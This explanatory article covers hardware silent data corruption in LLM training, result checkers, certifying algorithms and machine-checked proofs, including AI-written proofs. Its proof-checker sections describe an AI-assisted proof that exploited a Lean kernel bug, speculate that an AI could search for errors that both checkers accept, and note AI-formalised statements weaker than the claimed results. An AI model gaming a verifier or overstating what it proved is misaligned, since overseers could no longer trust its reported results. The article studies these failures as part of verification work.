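Redundancy is more effective against worn-out hardware, because two chips seldom develop the same defect. Training a large language model can use thousands of GPUs for months, so even rare defects matter. Some cause silent data corruption, in which the hardware produces a wrong result without signaling an error.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of silent corruption at Meta and Google. Meta had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours while training on 16,000 GPUs and attributed roughly 1.4 per cent of the failures to silent corruption, or about one every eight days. Google reported a case every one to two weeks in its clusters. Neither figure includes corruption that nobody noticed.

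Zheng's team studied 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Thirteen had disrupted training jobs, and the other ten had failed offline tests that used real training workloads. Some faults crashed the job with an error message that pointed to correct code. Others caused a sudden jump in the loss, the measure of prediction error that training is supposed to reduce.

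In one case, engineers ran the same job ten times from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training. The loss jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and jumped again in several later runs, each time at a different step. A software bug would normally appear at the same step, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware. In such cases, teams often spend days or weeks looking for a nonexistent software bug before they suspect the hardware.

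Testing new hardware more thoroughly would have prevented only some of these problems. Tests before deployment caught 25 per cent of the faults. Another 25 per cent appeared within two months, 10 per cent within six, and the remaining 40 per cent after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more over time.

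The errors were also selective. One GPU multiplied matrices incorrectly in single precision but correctly in double precision and in 16-bit formats. Another went wrong in single precision only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. The chips' error-correcting codes didn't catch these errors, because they protect numbers in memory and the faults were in the arithmetic. Temperatures and clock speeds looked normal.

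Operators usually look for defective GPUs with synthetic stress tests, such as multiplying large matrices repeatedly. In ByteDance's comparison, three such tools found 20, 30 and 37.5 per cent of the GPUs known to be defective. Another 2026 paper puts the share of faulty devices that diagnostic suites detect at about 70 per cent. The result depends heavily on which faults are in the sample. At ByteDance, some GPUs failed every time engineers replayed the workload that had exposed them, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million replays. By the formula for random tests, engineers would need about 300 million replays for a 95 per cent chance of catching a fault that rare.

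### Finding the faulty GPU by replay

ByteDance's diagnosis system, SDCHunter, replays the actual training job instead of running a synthetic test. In large training jobs, many groups of GPUs each hold a copy of the same model and normally process different data. When something looks wrong, SDCHunter splits these groups in half, gives both halves the same data and reruns fewer than 100 steps from the last good checkpoint. It then compares hashes (short numerical fingerprints) of the values that pass between stages of the model. If the machines are healthy, the two halves should match bit for bit.

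As with any duplication, a mismatch between the two halves does not show which one is wrong, so SDCHunter runs a third copy on spare machines and accepts the majority result. Engineers remove the suspect group and restart training within an hour. Meanwhile, SDCHunter replays the problem step offline on the suspect group and a healthy one, comparing them layer by layer until it finds the first value that differs and the GPU that produced it. This usually takes less than another hour. By the time the paper appeared, ByteDance had used the system in 40 incidents.

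Working in two steps reduces the overhead. Comparing hashes only between stages of the model slowed the replay by less than 4 per cent, while checking the output of every operation slowed it by 684 per cent. Detailed monitoring also changed the timing inside the chips, and two defective GPUs made fewer errors while engineers monitored them closely.

SDCHunter found every GPU in the group's sample of confirmed defects, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the sample included only GPUs whose faults had already been found, and SDCHunter was one of the main ways of finding them. When the researchers inserted errors, it caught 91 per cent of them. It also starts only after someone notices a crash or an unusual training loss, while checksum methods look for errors throughout training.

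### Why replay needs deterministic arithmetic

The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms, so two healthy groups of GPUs can get different bits from the same data. A failed network card, for example, can make the communication software combine subtotals in a different order. Changing the number of GPUs from 64 to 128 altered the loss more than a defective GPU did. In an ordinary training system, an operator would therefore learn almost nothing about the hardware from a mismatch.

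ByteDance's engineers removed these differences by fixing the order of every addition and the pattern of communication between machines. Training still uses random choices, such as the order of the data, but the software can reproduce them exactly. They keep these settings on during normal training so that a replay repeats the operations that led to the problem.

The settings changed the time per training step by less than 0.01 per cent and cut debugging time by 70 per cent. Determinism slowed Thinking Machines Lab's server much more, probably because a server's batches, unlike training batches, change size with demand. ByteDance's figure also does not include the work of rewriting some GPU routines.

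Replay cannot detect a fault that affects every group in the same way. Zheng and colleagues consider this unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and fail independently. That assumption is reasonable for worn-out chips, but a design error like the Pentium's would produce the same wrong bits on every GPU of that model. So would a bug in the training software. A match can still help engineers narrow down the cause of a problem. If a jump in the loss recurs at the same step on different machines, a worn-out GPU is an unlikely cause, so they can concentrate on the code and the data.

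## Checking the answer instead of the computation

Repeating a calculation can expose an intermittent hardware fault but not a mistake in the program, so Manuel Blum argued that programs should check their results in a different way. After solving an equation, for example, a program can substitute the answer back into it, as Wilkinson did when he calculated residuals by hand. A checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects a finished answer and is simpler or requires less computing than the original computation.

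### Freivalds' test for matrix products

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast check for matrix multiplication, now the main operation in training AI models. The usual method of multiplying two n × n matrices, A and B, takes n³ multiplications. Suppose a program returns C as the product. The checker tosses a coin to set each entry of a vector r to 0 or 1, then compares A(Br) with Cr. The two are always equal if C is correct. The comparison requires three matrix-vector products, each taking at most n² multiplications.

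Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], written row by row. The correct product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but suppose the program returns 51 as the last entry. There are four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

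Two of the four vectors expose the error, and at least half of the possible vectors will whenever C is wrong. Let D be the difference AB − C, and suppose the entry in row i and column j of D is not zero. Row i of Dr is that entry times rⱼ, plus other terms that don't depend on rⱼ. If the other terms add up to zero, rⱼ = 1 exposes the error; otherwise, rⱼ = 0 does. So whatever the other coin tosses were, at least one of the two values of rⱼ exposes the error.

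After k independent trials, the chance of accepting a wrong product is therefore at most 2⁻ᵏ. For n = 10,000, twenty trials bring it below one in a million and take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the product itself. Drawing the entries of r from more than two values also lowers the chance of error. The survey *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a way to compare sets by giving each element a random label from p values, where p is prime. A single comparison of the label totals then misses a difference with probability at most 1/p.

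### Random and fixed checks

The 2⁻ᵏ bound holds for any wrong answer fixed before the checker draws the vector, whatever caused the error, even if somebody designed the answer to pass the test. This is much stronger than the guarantee from random testing, which depends on how often a program fails on typical inputs.

A vector known in advance gives no such protection. Suppose the checker always uses (1, 1), which compares the row sums. A program that returns 44 and 49 in the second row, instead of 43 and 50, will pass every time because the errors of +1 and −1 cancel. A fresh random vector would expose the error half the time.

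In *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, Wasserman and Blum (1997) proposed a compromise for systems that must respond quickly. The program generates random bits before it starts work and reuses them for many checks. This is especially useful for a fixed linear transformation y = Mx, such as a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The program can build a vector r from the random bits and calculate w = Mᵀr once in advance. For each new x, it only has to confirm that r·y equals w·x, apart from rounding. When x and y each have 1,000 entries, the check takes 2,000 multiplications, while multiplying by M directly takes a million.

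Reusing the vector r weakens the guarantee in two ways. First, if a fault keeps producing the same error and the check misses it once, the check will miss it every time. Second, someone who can see which answers pass can work out r. Submitting a matrix product with an error in a single column reveals whether the corresponding entry of r is 0 or 1, so n attempts reveal all n entries. They can then construct wrong answers that pass because the errors cancel when multiplied by r.

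### Programs that test and correct themselves

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that for some functions, a program that is usually right can be made almost always right without anyone finding its bugs. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains their method, which runs the program on random inputs instead of the one whose answer is needed.

Suppose a multiplication program always gets 17 × 23 wrong. The self-corrector splits both numbers at random, say into 5 + 12 and 9 + 14, and asks the program for the four smaller products:

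5 × 9 + 5 × 14 + 12 × 9 + 12 × 14 = 45 + 70 + 108 + 168 = 391.

In the full method, the split wraps around at the top of the number range, like hours on a clock, and the corrector subtracts a known amount to compensate. Each part is then equally likely to be any number in the range. If the program fails on at most one in 16 pairs of inputs, all four products are right at least three-quarters of the time. The corrector repeats the process with new splits and returns the most common answer. To reduce the chance of error to one in a million, Warmbrand's formula requires 166 rounds, or 664 multiplications. A program that fails much less often needs far fewer rounds.

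The corrector works only if the program's failure rate is low enough, so a self-tester has to establish this first. The tester needs no reference results. For a program that calculates remainders, it uses the fact that the remainder of a sum can be found from the remainders of its parts. For example, 10 and 12 leave remainders of 3 and 5 when divided by 7. These add up to 8, which leaves a remainder of 1, and so does 22, the sum of 10 and 12. The tester picks random pairs of numbers and counts how often the program's answers break this rule. A program that always returned 0 would pass, much as base-2 logarithms pass one of the ELEFUNT identities, so the tester also checks that adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the remainder.

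For multiplication with remainders, a tester that runs about 7,100 rounds has at least a 99 per cent chance of passing a program that fails on at most one input in 864, and at least the same chance of rejecting a program that fails on at least one input in 16. If the failure rate is between those two, the tester may pass or reject the program.

A second program might share the first one's mistakes, so Blum and his colleagues required the tester to take less time, not counting its calls to the program being tested, than any correct program for the function. A tester that fast cannot compute the function on its own.

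Self-correction works only under two conditions. The function's value at one input must be related to its values at random other inputs, which is true of multiplication but not of most functions. The program must also behave the same way in use as it did in the test. If it does, the corrector works whether the program's errors on a few inputs are accidental or deliberate, because it never relies on any particular input.

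### A checker for division

Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium Division Bug*, proposed building checkers and correctors into hardware and software. They specified versions for multiplication and division that would work with any arithmetic processor and correct wrong results, whatever the cause, throughout the chip's life.

Because of rounding, multiplying a quotient by the divisor rarely gives back the dividend exactly. Andrew Schulman, who introduced Coe's article on the Pentium, tried this on a cheap eight-digit calculator. It gave 4195835/3145727 as 1.3338204, correct to every digit shown, but multiplying back gave 4195834.8, which is 0.2 too low. Rounding the quotient to seven decimals can by itself shift the product by up to 0.16, and the calculator also had to shorten the product to eight digits. A checker must therefore allow a small difference, and errors within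 that allowance will pass. The flawed Pentium's discrepancy on the same division was 256, more than a thousand times the calculator's.

When the check fails, the program can try an equivalent division, because p/d equals pr/(dr) for any non-zero r. The 1994 software patch did this with r = 15/16, but it relied on a complete list of dangerous patterns. Checking the quotient by multiplying it by the divisor requires neither such a list nor knowledge of how the chip divides. This check would also have worked for Nicely in 1994, since the Pentium's multiplier didn't use the faulty table.

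### Answers that come with certificates

Some answers are hard to check without extra information. Mathematica 4.2, a widely used mathematics program, once returned 2 as the smallest x that satisfies both x = 1 and x = 2. Substituting 2 into the first equation exposes the mistake. If the program had correctly reported that there was no solution, the user would have had nothing to substitute. The program could also have output a reason, such as that subtracting one equation from the other gives 0 = 1. Extra output that lets a checker confirm an answer without repeating the computation is called a certificate, and a certifying algorithm produces one with every answer.

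The standard example concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A graph is two-colourable if each point can be coloured red or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. An ordinary program only answers yes or no, while a certifying program also returns evidence for its answer. For a yes, the evidence is the colouring, which a checker can confirm by going through the lines one at a time. For a no, it is a closed loop with an odd number of lines, which can't be two-coloured because the colours must alternate around the loop and the last point would have the same colour as the first.

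Finding these certificates takes little extra work. The program colours one point red, its neighbours blue, their neighbours red and so on, and records the point from which it reached each new one. If a line joins two points of the same colour, the program follows the records back from both ends until the two trails meet. The trails and the line form an odd loop.

To accept that a graph is not two-colourable, the user only needs to see that it contains an odd loop and that an odd loop rules out two colours, without knowing that every graph that is not two-colourable contains one. McConnell and colleagues stress this difference because it lets people rely on algorithms they could not follow.

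Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted the idea after a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. In 1991 LEDA's developers added a program that tested whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn with no lines crossing. According to *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011), they had tried the program on only a few graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. The bug took several days to find. The published algorithm was correct, which was partly why users had trusted the program, but the programmer had implemented it incorrectly.

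The program already returned an embedding for planar graphs, which lists the lines around each point in order. A checker follows the lines to count the regions of the drawing, including the outside, and tests Euler's formula for connected graphs:

points + regions = lines + 2.

A square with one diagonal has 4 points, 5 lines and 3 regions, so both sides are 7.

For a non-planar graph, the new version identified one of two small graphs within it, possibly with extra points along the small graph's lines. One of the two has five points, with each pair joined by a line, making ten lines. If it could be drawn without crossings, Euler's formula would require seven regions. But each region has at least three sides and each line borders at most two regions, so there can be at most six. Finding these small graphs was slow at first, with a running time that grew as the square of the graph's size,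 and Mehlhorn and Näher took some time to develop a version as fast as the original test.

In his lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms*, which share the survey's title, Mehlhorn says LEDA made certificates a design principle in 1995. Every run then became a test, even when nobody knew the answer beforehand. A failed check doesn't always mean the answer is wrong, since the mistake may be in the certificate.

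Checkers can also contain mistakes. One LEDA program solves a problem like arranging as many dates as possible between a dating service's clients, with at most one date per client. It returns a list of pairs and a certificate that no list could be longer. The checker published in the LEDA book confirmed the length but, as Alkassar and colleagues report, did not check whether any client appeared twice, so it could have accepted an invalid list. Mehlhorn defended such checkers until 2011 because they were so simple, then turned to formal proofs of their correctness.

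More than 100 certifying algorithms were known by 2010, including ones for most problems in an introductory algorithms course. But McConnell and colleagues knew of no certificate for a minimum cut, the set of lines with the lowest total weight whose removal splits a graph in two. They also proved that every deterministic program can be made certifying in a weak sense, with little increase in running time. The construction requires a formal proof that the program is correct, so it doesn't help a user who doesn't have one.

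### Checksums for matrix calculations

A certificate usually requires a new algorithm, but a checksum can be added to an existing matrix calculation. In 1984, Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham of the University of Illinois proposed a checksum method that can detect and locate a single wrong entry. Before multiplying, the program sums each column of A and each row of B. In the earlier example, the column sums of A are (4, 6), and multiplying them by B gives (62, 72), which must be the column sums of the product. The row sums of B are (11, 15), and multiplying A by them gives (41, 93), which must be the product's row sums.

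With 51 as the last entry, the returned product has row sums of 41 and 94 and column sums of 62 and 73. The second row and the second column are both 1 too high, so the entry where they cross should be 50.

Checking both row and column sums also catches the errors of +1 and −1 that cancelled in a single row, since they fall in different columns. Four errors can still cancel, as in the matrix [[20, 21], [42, 51]], which has the correct row and column sums even though every entry is wrong. An electrical fault is unlikely to produce such a pattern, so fixed sums are a reasonable defence against faulty hardware, but they are a poor defence against anybody who wants a wrong answer to pass.

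In AI training, rounding is a more serious problem for checksums than cancellation. If a row has 1,024 entries between 1 and 2, stored in bfloat16, neighbouring numbers are about 0.008 apart. By the statistical estimate that von Neumann and Goldstine considered, rounding the entries typically shifts their sum by about 0.07, so a hardware error of 0.05 in one entry would be indistinguishable from rounding. Raising the tolerance hides more real errors, while lowering it makes the checker reject correct results. Checks that use random vectors have the same problem, because they must allow for the same rounding.

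### AEGIS

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way round the problem. Its system, AEGIS, checks for silent data corruption while ByteDance trains its language models. The matrix units in modern GPUs multiply bfloat16 numbers but add up the products in single precision, rounding the total to bfloat16 only at the end. AEGIS calculates its checksums from the single-precision totals, before that rounding.

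The team measured the effect by inserting errors into a training run. When the errors were as large as the typical checksum difference in single precision, AEGIS's method caught 98 per cent of them. Checksums of the rounded bfloat16 results caught none of these, and caught every error only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

AEGIS treats a mismatch as only a warning. It saves the row with the largest discrepancy and recalculates it later, while the GPU is waiting for data from other machines. It reports a fault only if the two results differ in at least one bit, so the training software must perform its additions in a fixed order. The tolerance doubles after a warning and shrinks again when no more appear.

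The team also found a low-compute check for attention, the operation that determines how much each token in a text draws on the others. The weights for each token add up to 1. During training, the software uses these weights to redistribute a set of numbers, and the total must stay the same. Suppose the numbers are 1 and 2, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for the first and 0.4 and 0.6 for the second. The results are 0.7 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.5 and 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.5, which add up to 3. A fault that changes 0.7 to 0.9 would raise the total to 3.2, so comparing the totals also tests the earlier steps that produced the weights.

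AEGIS's other method uses redundancy. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them when needed. AEGIS compares short fingerprints of the original and recalculated results. Each fingerprint combines all the values bit by bit, so it reveals any single changed bit, though two errors in the same bit position would cancel. In one case, the comparison exposed a flipped bit in a GPU's memory that the built-in error correction had missed.

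Over 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents of silent corruption and traced them to 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a job with around 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, so an operator who waited for crashes would have missed most of them. AEGIS slowed training by 0.86 per cent on jobs with around 10,000 GPUs.

Comparing repeated calculations detected 12 of the incidents, and checksums, including warnings based on unusually large differences, detected the other six. These counts don't show which method works better, because AEGIS calculated checksums for only a sample of operations to limit the slowdown. Checksums also cover just matrix multiplication and attention, while comparing repeated calculations covers many other steps. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, calculating all the checksums raised the average slowdown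 to at most 2.35 per cent.

The team also ran AEGIS on eight machines with known faults. It detected all eight within ten training runs each, although no single method caught them all. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests detected two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to those tests, because the machines had passed offline tests before they entered the cluster, so the sample left out the faults such tests find easily.

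One alarm came from a software bug. The training program had read invalid data and overwritten part of its memory, so the repeated calculation no longer matched the original. Repeating the calculation exposed the bug only because the damage affected just one of the two runs.

Lei and colleagues replayed whole training jobs and investigated unexplained crashes to look for faults that AEGIS had missed. They found one more faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not check.

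## Machine-checked proofs of arithmetic

A check such as AEGIS's tests one calculation at a time, after the hardware has done it. Engineers can prove a divider correct before anyone makes a chip, and the proof covers every division the divider could perform. For the Pentium's longest number format, that means about 8.5 × 10³⁷ pairs of significands. Such a proof can involve thousands of small steps, and people would make mistakes checking them by hand, so a program called a proof checker verifies them.

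### What a proof about a divider contains

The theorem usually has this form: for every dividend p and non-zero divisor d, the circuit returns p/d, correctly rounded. Before a computer can process this statement, someone has to define in a formal language what the circuit does and what "correctly rounded" means.

Edelman gives a short proof that base-4 SRT division works. Rearranging the Pentium's rule for the next remainder, pₖ₊₁ = 4(pₖ − qₖd), and applying it from the first step onwards gives

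p/d = q₀ + q₁/4 + … + qₖ₋₁/4ᵏ⁻¹ + (pₖ/d)/4ᵏ.

The final term is the error after k digits. If every remainder stays between −8d/3 and 8d/3, this error is below 10⁻²⁰ after the Pentium's 34 steps.

Induction shows that the remainders do stay in that range. The starting remainder is in range, because p is less than 2 and d is at least 1. Each later one is in range if the table supplies a suitable digit. The digit 2, for example, is meant for remainders between 4/3 and 8/3 times d. At these two extremes the next remainder is

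4(4/3 d − 2d) = −8/3 d and 4(8/3 d − 2d) = 8/3 d,

so it never leaves the range. In the flawed Pentium's five bad cells, the digit 0 makes the next remainder about ten times d, and the induction fails.

A proof checker goes through such an argument line by line. Each line cites a rule, for example that multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number preserves it, and the checker confirms that the line has the form the rule allows. Checking the steps takes no insight, but finding them can be very hard, and people often use search programs to help. A mistake in the search only wastes time, because the checker rejects any line that doesn't follow.

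### Proofs at AMD and Intel

Randal Bryant of Carnegie Mellon University showed how to automate the induction step for a divider's table. He used binary decision diagrams, compact graphs of functions whose inputs and outputs are bits. Each node branches on the value of one bit, and the diagram merges branches that would continue identically. A full table showing whether 64 bits contain an odd number of 1s would need 2⁶⁴ rows. The diagram needs only 127 nodes, because at each bit it only has to distinguish whether the count so far is odd or even. To prove that something never happens, a program builds the diagram of a function that outputs 1 when it happens, then confirms that no path leads to 1.

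Diagrams for a complete division grow exponentially with the length of the numbers, so Bryant analysed a single step, with any divisor and any remainder in the permitted range. His 1996 paper showed that Intel could have found the bad table entries this way, and that the same analysis could generate a correct table. Edelman added that a verifier must account for table cells that no division can reach, or it may reject a correct table. He was also unsure whether Bryant's method would work directly on the Pentium.

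AMD, Intel's main competitor, was then developing its K5 processor. The K5 performed division in microcode, a short program inside the chip, and its quotient digits varied in precision, so the usual theory of SRT division did not cover it. In 1995 AMD's Tom Lynch worked with J Strother Moore and Matt Kaufmann, the developers of the theorem prover ACL2. They translated the microcode into a formal language, wrote a proof by hand and turned it into a series of statements for ACL2 to verify. The hand proof needed many additions and changes before ACL2 accepted it.

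Their theorem is that when the K5 divides any number in its 80-bit format by any nonzero number in that format, the microcode returns the exact quotient, rounded once according to the selected mode. This holds for all of the standard's rounding modes with a precision of up to 64 bits.

David Russinoff then analysed the K5's square root in the same way, and AMD changed the microcode as a result. For AMD's next major processor, the Athlon, the proofs covered the circuit designs themselves. The team used a program to translate the designs into ACL2 and ran about 80 million test cases through the translation. Every result matched AMD's own simulator. When the team tried to prove the designs correct, they still found bugs, which AMD fixed before making the chip.

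Intel's Itanium had no division circuit at all. Its software started from an approximate reciprocal and improved the answer with fused multiply-adds, which round only once. The three-digit machine can divide 2 by 3 like this, using 0.333 as the reciprocal of 3:

- 2 × 0.333 = 0.666, a first estimate of the quotient
- 2 − 3 × 0.666 = 0.002, the exact remainder
- 0.666 + 0.002 × 0.333 = 0.666666, which rounds to 0.667

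The result is correctly rounded, but one example doesn't show that it always will be. John Harrison at Intel used the proof assistant HOL Light to prove correct rounding for all the division routines that Intel recommended for the Itanium. The work also improved Intel's understanding of the theory, which let it make some of the routines considerably faster.

### The Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians had a similar problem with proofs that relied on long computations. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of the space than the one grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, which he completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 300 pages of text and several gigabytes of programs and data. Like Tucker's proof about the Lorenz attractor, it used interval arithmetic to establish inequalities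 that nobody could check by hand.

The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. After about four years, their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees "have run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal published the written part of the proof in 2005.

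By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof that a computer could check in full. A team of more than twenty people finished it in August 2014, after finding and repairing a gap in the original written argument. Checking the inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor-hours.

Much of the calculation consisted of linear programs, which are problems of finding the largest value of a quantity under linear constraints. For example, suppose we want the largest value of x + y given that x + 2y ≤ 4 and 2x + y ≤ 5. A solver may need a long search, but its answer can come with a certificate for checking it. In this example, the certificate says to add a third of each constraint, which gives x + y ≤ 3. HOL Light only had to check this kind of arithmetic, so the solver could be ordinary, unverified software.

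Flyspeck left a small amount for people to check. Its main theorem, in HOL Light, assumes a classification of several thousand graphs that the team proved in a different proof assistant, Isabelle. Readers therefore have to confirm that the statement of the classification means the same thing in both systems.

Flyspeck followed earlier work of this kind on the four-colour theorem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that Georges Gonthier's 2005 formal version of the proof, written for the proof assistant now called Rocq, runs to about 60,000 lines.

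### Verified checkers

Flyspeck's approach to linear programs also works for other problems. A team that wants reliable answers from a large piece of software can have it produce certificates and otherwise leave it as it is. The team then needs to formally verify only the program that checks the certificates.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that any colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 in red and blue must give the same colour to three numbers with a² + b² = c². Their program's proof took up 200 terabytes. Another group then confirmed the result with a checker that they had proved correct in the proof assistant Rocq. Errors in the search program no longer mattered, because the checker would have rejected a proof containing a false step.

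Mehlhorn and his colleagues also produced machine-checked proofs for the certifying algorithms in LEDA. They used an automatic verifier to show that the checkers' C code meets its specification, and they used Isabelle to prove that a valid certificate implies a correct answer. Nobody had to verify LEDA's planarity test itself, which is far more complicated than its checker.

### How AI changed the cost

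Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most projects. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from fuzz tests, programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these tests would finish normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи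 AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq, 900 times as many as for seL4. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

The two projects proved different things, so they shouldn't be compared by line count alone. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires. Most of Claude's proofs show only that a program doesn't crash, so a library that returned the wrong data would still pass. Claude went further with the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel, proving that it follows the published specification.

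The proofs also concern a model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) points out. If a real processor behaves differently from the model, whether because of a design error or a worn-out transistor, the theorem doesn't apply to it. Google DeepMind's proofs about the messaging app Signal depend on a similar model of a different processor. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. No proof covers those 26,000 lines, so people have to trust them. They make up only 0.4 per cent of the total but are three times as long as seL4's C code.

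One way to gain confidence in a model is to test it against the system it describes, as the Athlon team did. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents translated functions from the standard Python interpreter into the formal language Lean. They ran each translation and the real interpreter on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about the translation. Like any test, this can miss a difference that appears only on rare inputs.

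Checking a formal proof can now take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete formal proof of the theorem, 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days. Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to examine the proof. His own computer ran out of memory, so he had to borrow one with 96 processor cores.

### Bugs in proof checkers

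A language model can invent false steps, but many people thought this would matter little in formal proofs. In *Prediction*, a December 2025 blog post, Martin Kleppmann argued that the proof checker would reject such steps, and wrote that it is "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past" the checker.

The Collatz conjecture concerns a simple procedure: halve a number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1. Repeating this always seems to lead to 1, but nobody had proved that it does. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with the help of AI, that Lean accepted. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part of the program that decides whether a proof is valid.

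Lean's creator explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). For certain complicated definitions, the kernel builds a simplified version and checks that instead. The simplified version left out any parameter that the original never used, so the kernel didn't check it. Someone could put a meaningless expression there and derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Three days after Kumar published, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour.

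Lean users can also recheck a proof with nanoda, a separate checker written by a different programmer in a different programming language. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug that its developer had just fixed. The disproof happened to place its bad expression where both programs would miss it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Two unrelated bugs will seldom let the same accidental error through, but a capable system searching for anything that both checkers accept can look for an error that exploits both bugs.

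Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, was pessimistic about second checkers, writing in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He would rather keep the kernel small. Isabelle and HOL Light start from a few basic axioms and derive features such as recursive functions from them, so a mistake in that derivation cannot create a contradiction. Lean and Rocq build more of these features into the kernel, and several of Rocq's soundness bugs came from those built-in features. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though fewer than some other systems.

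Two days later there was evidence that a second checker is useful, even though it had failed in the widely known case. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for more mistakes. De Moura reports that the system found several and that nanoda caught all of them.

Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof shows that con-leche will never accept a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is somewhat circular. A bug in the compiler could also undermine con-leche, so the developers produced a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler.

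Errors outside the kernel can also mislead users. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) used a bug in how Lean extracts pieces of text to make a nonsensical proof of the theorem appear on screen with the usual tick marks.

### Whether the theorem is the right one

Even a flawless proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Someone who writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers" has written a false statement, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

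This mistake is fairly harmless because it makes the statement false, so no proof of it will pass. A statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof.

Buzzard also looked at a collection of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. For example, the Lean code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, proves Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that Lean had checked it could easily assume so.

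Reading the formal statement is not always practical. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Understanding the statement means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't leave a group off the list, since that would make the theorem false. But a definition that lets in too much would only make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof is no evidence against that kind of error.

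Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written and formal versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite, and found that the arguments did not correspond. An AI system translating a proof into Lean can replace a faulty step with a sound one, so a successful check supports the theorem but not necessarily the written proof.

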